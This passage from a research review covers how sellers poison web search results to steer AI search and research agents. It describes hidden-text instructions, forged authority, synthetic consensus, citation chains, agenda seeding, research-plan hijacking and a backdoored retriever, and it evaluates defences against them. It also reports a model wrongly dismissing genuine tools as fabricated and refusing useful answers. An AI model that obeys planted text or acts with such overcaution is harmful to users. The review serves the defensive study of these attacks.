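| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |

The last column is the previous two multiplied together, as in the formula for splitting the risk. It counts all reports that name the product, including any that warn against it, so the rate of endorsement may be somewhat lower.

STORM retrieved almost five times as many pages as OmniThink, but was only a third more likely to retrieve the altered one. The systems differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much searching more raises the risk. Still, the result fits the evidence from Korn's experiment that an agent's searches overlap heavily. That overlap also lets an attacker reach most runs with a single page.

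Altering the three most frequently retrieved pages in each cluster raised exposure to 66% to 88%, and 33% to 46% of all reports then named the product. In another test, the systems received whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, with the attacker's text at the end. The attacker's text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the product.

The attack's success depended on the topic. Among runs that retrieved the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside-assistance service, while at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency investment. For two clusters about food supplements, the searches returned few recurring public pages, so the attack had almost no pages to alter. The attack was more successful in a later test with a more varied set of 460 supplement questions. Co-STORM retrieved altered content for 22% of the questions and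 named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

These figures are not estimates for web searches in general. Zhang and colleagues picked topics where people often rely on community advice, and they chose the target pages by observing the systems' own searches for the test questions. An attacker would have to guess which pages to target from ordinary searches on the same topic. The systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was much harder to mislead than GPT-4.1-mini, so newer models might name the product less often. They might still retrieve the altered page as often, since retrieval depends largely on the search engine.

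Zhang and colleagues could not attack commercial research agents, but they counted the sources these agents cited for the same 176 questions. Publicly editable sites accounted for 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, and in every cluster, it cited at least one such page for several questions. OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages among 748 citations. It may have read others without citing them, but the difference suggests that developers have considerable control over how exposed their agents are to editable pages.

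### The value of the top result

A page that gets into the search results may still fail to influence an agent if it appears far down the list. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured the effect of position using static retrieval. They saved ten real search results for each of 225 shopping questions in Chinese, then replaced the main brand on some of the pages with an invented one and changed nothing else on them.

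Altering only the top result produced fooled rates of 2% to 27% across the models tested this way, compared with 1% to 4% when the single altered page ranked anywhere from second to tenth. Altering the top three results produced rates of 13% to 74% across 12 models, with the most vulnerable models fooled in more than half of cases. Fooled rates generally rose with the number of altered pages.

The top result was also the easiest for attackers to influence. For 52% of the questions, it came from a site that allows public posting, compared with 19% of results in fourth to tenth place. A comment on such a page benefits from the site's reputation with the search engine.

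Dong and colleagues often got much higher rates with bad pages at the bottom of the results, but those pages were written to mislead. Luo and Chen changed the name in ordinary reviews, which competed against up to nine others about real brands.

The invented brands fooled the models most often where the models had little knowledge of real ones. With the top three results altered, the average fooled rate was 82% for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers. Turning on reasoning raised the fooled rate by 9 and 18 percentage points in the two models tested, whereas Bi and colleagues found that reasoning helped search agents. Perhaps reasoning is more useful when a model can look up doubtful claims, since the models in Luo and Chen's test were limited to the same ten pages.

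### Sets of pages that support each other

The experiments with linked pages in *EcoGEO* measured how often agents recommended an invented product. The product always had a place in the first results, in fifth position out of ten, and the agents could run up to five searches and open up to five pages. On 64 general questions, the recommendation rates were:

| Model | One page | Six separately optimized pages | Linked set of pages |
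|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 39% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 39% | 61% | 75% |

On 121 shopping questions, the linked set beat the single page by a smaller margin of 12 to 16 percentage points. Rewriting the single page with an existing optimization method gave no consistent improvement, which agrees with the results of Puerto and colleagues.

The linked set consisted of an entry page that looked like a buying guide and six pages styled as reviews, news articles, forum threads and similar sources. The entry page may have contributed more to the set's success than agents following links between the pages. GPT-5.1 opened the attacker's first result in 42% of runs on the general questions when that result looked like a buying guide, and in 14% when it looked like an official product page. When the researchers made GPT-5.1 open the entry page, it recommended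 the product 77% of the time if the page had no links and 89% of the time if it had them. Following links was probably not the main reason for the set's success, because agents did so in at most 19% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed one on the general questions, but the linked set still increased its recommendations from 41% to 56%.

The design also included a data void, so searching for the product by name returned pages from the attacker's set. GPT-5.1 searched for the product by name in 36% of its runs on the general questions.

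### Poison that gets lost on the way

Many systems split documents into short passages before retrieving and reranking them. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned documents still work against such systems. On three standard question sets, three earlier attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time when the system only retrieved documents, but 12% to 37% of the time when it also split and reranked them.

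These attacks spread their persuasive content across a document, so a single passage often contained too little of it. Rerankers also prefer passages that answer the question on their own, while the attackers had optimized for overall similarity to the query. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for both steps, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. Splitting and reranking therefore protect mainly against attackers who haven't planned for them.

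Even the adapted attack required the attacker to know the target questions in advance. An attacker who doesn't could still use the kind of page Zhang and colleagues identified, where a short comment makes its whole point in one passage.

### Why sellers manipulate even when it hurts them

Sellers who optimize their pages are partly competing for a fixed number of recommendations, since a model that recommends five products will recommend five however many sellers optimize. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain shrinks as more sellers adopt the same method. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products, and found that however many sellers were already attacking, each of the others could gain by joining in. But when several did so, all four products received fewer recommendations than when nobody attacked.

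This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. Hu models it with two sellers of equally good products. Suppose they share a market worth $10,000 a month, and manipulating the AI's recommendations costs $1,000 a month and works 60% of the time. If only one seller succeeds, he gets the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has lost half its value because the recommendations have become less useful. If neither does, they split the full market. One seller's expected monthly profit is then:

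| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Seller manipulates | $7,000 | $3,100 |

The $7,000 is the expected value of a 60% chance of $10,000 and a 40% chance of $5,000, minus the cost. The $3,100 combines a 36% chance that both sellers succeed and get $2,500 each, a 24% chance that only this seller succeeds and gets $10,000, and a 16% chance that both fail and get $5,000 each, which adds up to $4,100 before the cost. Manipulating pays better in both columns, so both sellers do it, and each earns $1,900 less than if neither had.

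### When restraint can last

Sellers who compete every month have a reason not to manipulate, because a rival can retaliate. In an analysis that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hu first considers permanent retaliation, known as a *grim trigger*. Both sellers hold back until one manipulates, and then both manipulate forever. The first to manipulate gains $2,000 that month and loses $1,900 every month after.

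Whether this is worth it depends on how much he values future profits. If a dollar next month is worth a fraction δ of a dollar today, the later losses are worth $1,900 × δ / (1 − δ). They outweigh the gain when δ is at least 2,000 / 3,900, or about 51%. In general, restraint can last if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

where p is the probability that manipulation works, c is its cost as a share of the market, and β is the share of the market's value that remains when both succeed.

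Hu also considers a milder response, based on the strategy *tit for tat*, in which the rival retaliates for one month and both then return to holding back. The offender gains $2,000 in the first month and loses $3,000 in the second, so δ must be at least two thirds. Both thresholds rise quickly as manipulation gets cheaper:

| Monthly cost of manipulation | Lowest δ with permanent retaliation | Lowest δ with one month of retaliation |
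|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 51% | 67% |
| $500 | 64% | 83% |
| $50 | 76% | 98% |

The lowest cost may be the most realistic. Hu reports that the computing for the experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues cost about $15, $50 or $450, depending on the provider. An established company that expects to be in business for years could meet even the 98% threshold, but a seller who plans to drop the brand after a few months would not. When two sellers differ in patience, costs or success rates, whether the restraint lasts depends on the seller with the stronger temptation to break it.

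Hu's model also assumes that each seller can see at the end of the month whether the other has manipulated. In practice, a seller sees only that his product has slipped in the recommendations, which could have an innocent cause. Hu notes that this uncertainty would make restraint harder to sustain. In the example with a cost of $1,000, if a rival needed a year to notice the manipulation, the threshold for permanent retaliation would rise from 51% to about 95%.

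In this model, a safeguard that makes manipulation less effective can lead sellers to start manipulating. Suppose manipulation costs $500 and the sellers have a δ of 62%. If manipulation works 90% of the time, they hold back because their δ is above the threshold of 61%, and a fight would ruin the market for both. If a safeguard cuts the success rate to 60%, a fight does less damage, the threshold rises to 64%, and they start manipulating. Cutting the rate to 30% lowers the threshold to 58%, and they hold back again. This example affects only a narrow range of δ, so the result is more a warning about partial safeguards than a reason to avoid them.

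Hu also describes "futile defense regions", where capping the success rate has no effect. If sellers can choose how effective to make their manipulation and the cost stays at $500, the most profitable success rate in this example is about 61%. A safeguard that caps the success rate at 70% therefore leaves the temptation unchanged. Raising the cost of every attempt, for instance by penalizing sellers whose attempts fail, reduces the temptation at any success rate.

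All of this assumes that an honest seller earns half the market. A seller whose product doesn't exist earns nothing by holding back, so retaliation is no threat to him.

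## Tests of which sources agents believe, and of safeguards

Once a seller's pages appear in an agent's search results, his success depends on how the model weighs them against the other sources it reads. He can exploit models' tendency to favour sources that look official or familiar, claims that several sources seem to share, and text that reads like a direct answer to the question. Researchers have designed safeguards against some of these habits, but most of them work only if the attacker controls a minority of the sources.

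### Five ways to promote the same product

SearchGEO, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, tests different kinds of false evidence on the same tasks. Its 44 questions ask for recommendations on health, finance, legal problems and consumer software, for example supplements for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the attacker has an invented product or service to promote, and his content replaces either the top result of ten or the top three. There are five attack modes:

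1. *Hidden text.* A page looks neutral to a human visitor but contains extra text in its code that only a machine reads.
2. *Misleading snippet.* The snippet in the search results praises the product, but the page itself never mentions it.
3. *Forged authority.* A single source has invented credentials, such as a review in a made-up medical journal.
4. *Synthetic consensus.* Three sources of different kinds, such as a report, a forum thread and a news article, recommend the product without citing each other.
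5. *Citation chain.* An official-looking source recommends the product, a review cites that source, and a forum post cites both.

The hidden text came in two versions, one with an instruction to the agent and one with a made-up fact. Together with a clean run for comparison, that makes seven runs per question and 308 for each of 13 models. No model endorsed an invented product in a clean run. The table gives attack success rates over all attacked runs and for the three most effective modes, and the average number of searches per run:

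| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 4.9 |
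| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% | 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 2.7 |

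Hidden text and misleading snippets almost never worked. The main exception was Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions succeeded against it in 2% of runs, but made-up facts hidden in the same places succeeded in 18%. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to refuse suspicious instructions, but false evidence contains no instruction to refuse.

The overall rates understate the danger from an attacker who picks the best method, because half of the attacked runs used methods that rarely work. Success also varied by topic, and across all models, citation chains succeeded in 66% of runs about consumer software but only 18% of runs about finance.

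In 15% of the failed citation-chain runs, an AI grader found that the answer had still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim, compared with the same model's clean answer. Models also overrated the credibility of their own manipulated answers. On the software questions, they gave answers that endorsed the invented product an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate grader that was not told about the attack gave them 0.30.

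### More searches without more safety

Among the ten models that Bi and colleagues tested, those that searched more tended to be fooled less often. In SearchGEO, the number of searches and the attack success rate were barely correlated across 13 models (about 0.15). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched about equally often but ranked at opposite ends for attack success rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, and about a third of its searches went beyond the queries the attacker had prepared for and returned only genuine results. It still endorsed the invented product in 9% of attacked runs.

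The two most resistant models seem to have resisted manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini rarely searched more than once, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training. A high search count is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

### Three sources or one source three times

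Chen and colleagues also varied the number of false sources shown to Gemini 3 Flash. With synthetic consensus, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same forged authority two or three times made hardly any difference. Position didn't matter much either. Three false sources succeeded 77% of the time at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, and with only about 44 questions per position, the lower rate in the middle could easily be chance. Luo and Chen's finding that the top result has an advantage may apply only to pages that weren't written to mislead.

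A seller facing Gemini 3 Flash should therefore publish three pages in different guises instead of copying one page three times. Against some other models, copies are enough. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had nothing but the reports to go on. The models accepted these shares of the claims:

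| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

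The small models Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated copies as confirmation if they came from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave copies little extra weight but accepted every claim once the wording varied. Different wording is very weak evidence that two reporters worked separately, since any language model can reword a report in seconds.

The note in the last row said that all three reports were reprints of one wire story. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject every claim, true or false. Three reprints provide only as much evidence as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of the false claims when given only one report. It therefore seems to have treated the note as a warning, not as a reason to count the three reports as one.

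### Real tools rejected and fake ones recommended

A *skill* is an add-on that equips an AI agent for a particular job. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, in ten high-stakes situations such as running a payroll or trading. With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a useful answer, and in eight cases it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. When three invented sources recommended a skill that didn't exist, Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it each time and supplied the command to install it.

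The same attack on 18 cases from three families of skills fooled GPT-5.4-mini 17 times, the larger GPT-5.5 16 times and Claude never. But GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed almost nothing in the main test. Perhaps it knew a lot about real password managers and supplements but little about these new tools, which would fit the pattern Luo and Chen found for invented brands.

Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers changed four tasks to involve only reading information, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped dismissing OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of them. A model that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a rate of zero means little unless the model is also tested on genuine products.

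### Familiar names and official-looking addresses

Early experiments suggested that a source's credibility had little effect on whether models believed it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions. The models of the time relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

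Later studies found that the identity of the source matters. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts from invented sources, so that the reputations of real outlets could not affect the results. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from private individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Schuster developed a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

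*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with each other. With real articles about 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, and telling them not to favour any outlet hardly reduced the effect. Some of these preferences are sensible. For example, models chose a paper with the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s name on it 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

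A seller can't publish in a real newspaper but may be able to imitate one. Khan and colleagues warn of this because models that prefer an outlet often also prefer web addresses and account names that resemble its name. Their experiments didn't include counterfeit addresses or account names. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models that judge pictures of news pages. The outlet's brand and web domain clearly affected how credible the models found a page, while the author's name, other signs of authority and the page format mostly had no clear effect.

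However, well-known names don't always make false reports more believable. When Metales and colleagues attributed theirs to Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance did not rise. When the three reports were identical, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer of them under these names than under invented ones, as if identical wording from rival agencies were suspicious. These results may differ from those of Khan and colleagues because Khan's models had to choose between sources, whereas Metales's had to decide whether to believe a claim that no other source disputed.

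SearchGEO's results could also be biased if models favour text written in a particular AI's style. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attack content, and people then edited it. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample and tested it on GPT-5.4-mini. At most one of 308 results changed. But GPT-5.4-mini had also resisted nearly all the original content, so this check can't rule out an effect on models that are easier to persuade.

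### True answers to the wrong question

An attacker can also mislead an agent without publishing anything false. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer a user's question with the correct answer to a slightly different one. In its example, the user asks for the official winner of the Best Picture award, but the agent finds a page about the film that the presenters first announced and names that film.

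The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and changed a detail in each so that the answer changed. They mixed pages that correctly answered the altered questions into the search results for the original ones. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest fall was from 69.3% to 52.0%, for the research agent Tongyi DeepResearch on the XBench benchmark. In that test, the agent gave the answer to the altered question 27% of the time.

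Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same questions, probably because it rarely opened the misleading pages. In a sample of 100 runs per model, snippets from these pages appeared in the search results in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. Gemini was the most easily manipulated model in SearchGEO, where the results included the text of each page if it was available, so an agent couldn't protect itself by choosing what to open.

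Agreement between pages made the problem worse here too. Tongyi got 49.5% of the original questions right when it received ten records that all answered one altered question, and 73.0% when the ten records answered several different altered questions. The extra pages occasionally helped. Gemini's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it had used the answer to an altered question as a clue.

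A filter for false statements would let all these pages through. A seller could exploit this with an accurate page that closely matches a common request but fails one of its conditions, such as a page for travellers about a power bank that is too large to take on a plane. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that addressed the wrong question fell from 20.7% to 14.3% when the model was told to keep the user's conditions in mind and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports.

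### Warnings, and checks that models ignore

A warning in the prompt is the simplest safeguard against false evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote one that ranked types of evidence, asked for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and told the model to treat web content as potentially hostile. It reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 25% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17% to 6% on MiniMax-M2.7. As with the cautionary prompt in HAE-GEO, the benefit varied widely between models. Citation chains, which appear to supply the independent sources that the warning asks for, succeeded about as often on Gemini 3 Flash with the warning (68%) as without it (66%).

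The software around the model also matters. Running the same three models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up made forged authority less effective on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7, but raised its success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 27% to 59%. The researchers did not identify which part of the set-up was responsible.

A model may use a wrong answer even if it can recognize that the answer is wrong. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested separately whether models could judge a proposed answer and whether they adopted it when solving the problem. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when judging them. This is a reason to have a fixed procedure screen the evidence before the model answers.

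### A vote among ten sources

The most obvious procedure is a majority vote. Suppose an agent reads ten honest sources on whether a power bank passed a safety test. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the true answer gets at least six votes 97% of the time. This falls to 91% if an attacker controls one of the ten sources, 58% if he controls three, and 26% if he controls four. If he controls six, he has a majority and the vote is wrong every time.

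The agent would also be confident in the wrong answer. Each source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the two answers start out equally likely, the six false sources outnumber the four honest ones by two, so the agent would put the odds at 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%, in favour of the lie. If the agent knew that one person had written all six and counted them as a single ordinary source, the honest sources would outnumber it by three, and the odds would be 64 to 1, or 98%, in favour of the truth.

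In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates reports that all derive from one piece of evidence and finds that counting the reports instead of their origins can cause large errors in confidence. Models seem to count reports in this way. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), models classified suspicious network traffic using several tools, some of which gave corrupted results. When a model accepted a corrupted result, its explanation cited the number of agreeing tools 95% of the time.

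Voting among several AI agents doesn't prevent manipulation if they all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material decided for them.

For product recommendations, an attacker may need far fewer than six sources. If seven honest reviewers each recommend a different power bank, three fake reviews that all name a single power bank win the vote.

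### Finding the largest consistent group

RobustRAG, an earlier defence for static retrieval, has the model process each document separately, then combines the results using their keywords or likely next words. Each poisoned document can influence only its own share of the result, which allows a mathematical guarantee if the number of poisoned documents stays below a limit. But combining keywords loses information, especially in long answers.

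Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep whole documents instead:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The program finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
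4. The model writes its final answer from that group alone.

If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and the attacker controls fewer than half the documents, this procedure keeps all the honest documents and no others. If the checker occasionally makes mistakes, the guarantee covers attackers who control at most a fifth of the documents, and the chance that a malicious document gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. As in the liar game, the protection depends on the share of lies being limited.

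In the main tests, one of ten documents contained an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of questions about current events correctly when there was no attack, but only 49% when the bad document came first. With the ReliabilityRAG defence, it answered 76% correctly without an attack and 70% with one. The defence made a bigger difference for written biographies, which an AI judge scored out of 100. A bad document in last place reduced the score from 81 to 10 without the defence, and from 80 to 79 with it.

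For longer lists, Shen and colleagues add *reliability weighting*. The program draws 20 samples of two documents each from the top 50, and the chance of drawing a document falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. The model answers from each sample, and the program looks for the largest consistent group of answers. The last of the 50 documents has about a 2% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20 samples. But an attacker whose documents hold the top three places gets at least one of them into about 47% of samples.

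The method uses search ranking to measure reliability, which is questionable for shopping questions like Luo and Chen's, where the top result was the easiest to influence. It also assumes that honest documents seldom contradict each other. If seven honest documents recommend seven different power banks and the contradiction checker treats them as contradictory, the attacker's three documents form the largest consistent group.

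Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, instead have the model answer again with each document left out in turn. The program discards the document whose removal changes the answer most or makes the model more certain. No attack succeeded against this defense in their tests on factual questions, but checking five documents took six times as much computation. If two poisoned documents support the same false claim, removing only one may not change the answer, so the program may miss both. The researchers also exclude attacks on questions of opinion, where several answers may be acceptable.

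### A separate search for each answer

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs a second round of searches, because no method of choosing among the first results can be reliable if most of them are poisoned. The system first removes documents that repeat the words of the question suspiciously often or hardly at all. It gets a possible answer from each remaining document and runs a new search for each answer, excluding the documents the answers came from. The model then discards unsupported or conflicting claims from the new results, writes down what it already knows about the question, and uses both the remaining claims and its own knowledge to answer. A fixed program runs the follow-up searches, so the model doesn't decide whether to do them.

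Wei and colleagues added up to five poisoned documents per question to a collection from which each search returned five. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions:

| Poisoned documents per question | No defence | RobustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 3% |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | 5% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 5% |

With five poisoned documents, RobustRAG was hardly better than no defence, since most of what the model read could be false. ShieldRAG's separate searches were important to its success. When the system formed one possible answer from all the documents and searched only for that, the attack success rate with five poisoned documents rose from 5% to 22%. The rate rose to 19% when the second round could return documents the system had already used.

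Much of the protection may still come from the model's memory. ShieldRAG answered 77% of these questions correctly with five poisoned documents, while the same model without any documents answered 81% correctly. On two other sets of questions, accuracy was 57% with the poisoned documents and 56% without any documents, and 80% and 82%. Under heavy poisoning, ShieldRAG was therefore about as accurate as the model was without searching. The model has no memory of a newly invented brand, so these results may not carry over to fake products.

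The attacker in these tests also wrote only for the original question. In a further test on harder questions, he knew how the word filter worked and could revise his documents up to ten times, which raised his success rate from 20% to 27%. He still had no extra pages for the follow-up searches, which a seller could easily predict if the system searches for the seller's brand name.

### Counting origins instead of pages

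The vote among ten sources would give the right answer if the agent knew which pages had the same origin. Ordinary news has this problem too. Metales and colleagues found that about 19% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They built a filter that groups matching reports and shows the model only the earliest from each group. It caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded.

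A second filter checks names, places, dates and numbers, because someone who rewords a story usually keeps these, while an independent reporter finds new ones. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports, but it recognized only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on the same source. In a test that inserted claims into real news, using both filters reduced the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%. When the rewrites included invented details, phi4 still accepted 34%.

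The filters need a model to judge the remaining reports. A rule that accepted any claim with two separate origins let in 57% of lies that had ten copies. The filter misses each copy 8% of the time, so the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and the rule counts a missed copy as a second origin. Publishing more copies therefore helps an attacker get a lie past this rule.

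Other methods infer dependence from patterns of agreement. The one in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) looks for blocs of agents that tend to agree and reduces their combined weight. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, a standard method without such a correction estimated each tool's reliability from how well it agreed with the others. When two tools had the same corruption, the method rated them as almost certainly reliable.

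If one attacker writes six pages separately, with different details in each, there is no copied text for a filter to find. Metales and colleagues simulated a smaller version, with two sources that coordinated on a lie but didn't copy each other. Their filter had nothing to remove, and phi4 accepted 60% of the lies with or without it.

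## Attacks that work only because the agent acts

A page of false claims can mislead any model that reads it, whether or not the model chose the page. A search agent, unlike a passive receiver, also acts on what it reads. It writes new queries, chooses tools, saves notes and decides when to stop, and some agents can send messages or fill in forms. An attacker can therefore try to manipulate these actions as well as the agent's beliefs.

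### Changing what the agent looks for

Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call *agenda seeding*. The attacker invents a measure of quality on which his product scores far above its rivals, but never claims that the product is the best. He publishes a buying guide that introduces the measure as something most reviews overlook. An agent that reads the guide may look up the measure, which leads it to the attacker's other pages, where the scores appear.

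The researchers invented five products in each of 20 categories and gave them scores on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the four, and the attacker promoted the third-best. Three models each ran three rounds of searches and then ranked the products. Every attack used three pages, and the table shows how often the attacker's product came first:

| What the attacker's pages did | 18 honest pages per category | 6 honest pages per category |
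|---|---|---|
| Praised the product | 0% | 6% |
| Praised it and instructed AI assistants to rank it first | 5% | 1% |
| Introduced the invented measure | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the pages of praise in every run but sided with the majority of sources, which contradicted those pages. No honest page contradicted the invented measure because none mentioned it, so the attacker had in effect created a data void inside a topic that honest pages covered well.

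In 72% of the runs with 18 honest pages, the agent then searched for the invented measure by name. To test how much these follow-up searches mattered, Luo and colleagues also limited two of the models to one round of searching. The attacker's product came first in 5 of 80 runs with one round, compared with 10 of 80 with three. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from most of the matched comparisons. Later searches could lead to the attacker in this test, whereas in the test by Dong and colleagues they returned only genuine results.

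The attack did not depend on follow-up searches. General queries in the first round found the attacker's pages about the measure in 40% of runs with 18 honest pages and 82% of runs with six. A model under static retrieval could therefore fall for the same trick, and follow-up searches mainly give the attacker a second chance to get those pages in front of the model.

The models also differed in how they used the measure. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but ranked the attacker's product first in at most 7.5% of runs, while Qwen3.8-Flash ranked the product first in up to 47.5%. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, a setting that made agents easier to fool in the experiments by Bi and colleagues.

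### Taking over the research plan

Some agents write a plan before they do most of their searching. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that runs a first search, splits the question into subtasks and then researches each one. For each of 25 questions, they wrote five documents that each supplied one step of a misleading argument. If the first search picks up some of these documents, the agent may turn the argument into a subtask, and the searches for that subtask then retrieve more of them.

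With all five documents present, 26.4% of the content of the final reports matched the attacker's claims, with more weight given to claims likely to shape a reader's view. This figure may overstate the damage, because each false document starts from an uncontroversial premise and an honest report could well include some of those premises.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many levels of subtasks the agent worked through. With three false documents, the affected share stayed between 13% and 16% and did not rise steadily with depth. In shallow research, the attacker's slant was visible in how the report framed the topic, but in deeper research the same ideas appeared as plain statements of fact, which a reader is less likely to question.

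Reminding the agent of the user's original question each time it planned follow-up research cut the affected share from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten of the questions. It also made the reports more useful. To defend against agenda seeding, Luo and colleagues tried a related method, discarding follow-up queries that differed too much from the original question. This stopped 39% of the queries about the invented measure and 9% of normal ones, but the attacker's product came first exactly as often as before. Asking how a power bank scores on some measure is a reasonable way to research power banks, so the filter let most of these queries through.

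A prompt that told agents to cross-check sources worked better, lowering the rate at which the attacker's product came first from 20% to 9%. However, agents with this prompt chose the best product in only 86% of runs without an attack, down from 100%, mostly because they declined to choose. Luo and colleagues' own defence flags pages that the agent found by searching for a term that only one site had used. It lowered the attacker's first-place rate from 20% to 15% and did no harm in runs without an attack, but an attacker who mentioned the term on two sites got past it almost every time.

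### When the search tool belongs to the attacker

A search agent depends on a *retriever*, the model that compares a query with the stored documents and picks the closest matches. Training a retriever is expensive, so developers often download one that is already trained. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a retriever with a backdoor. The trigger can be an ordinary word in the user's question, such as "author", and the attacker doesn't have to add or change any documents.

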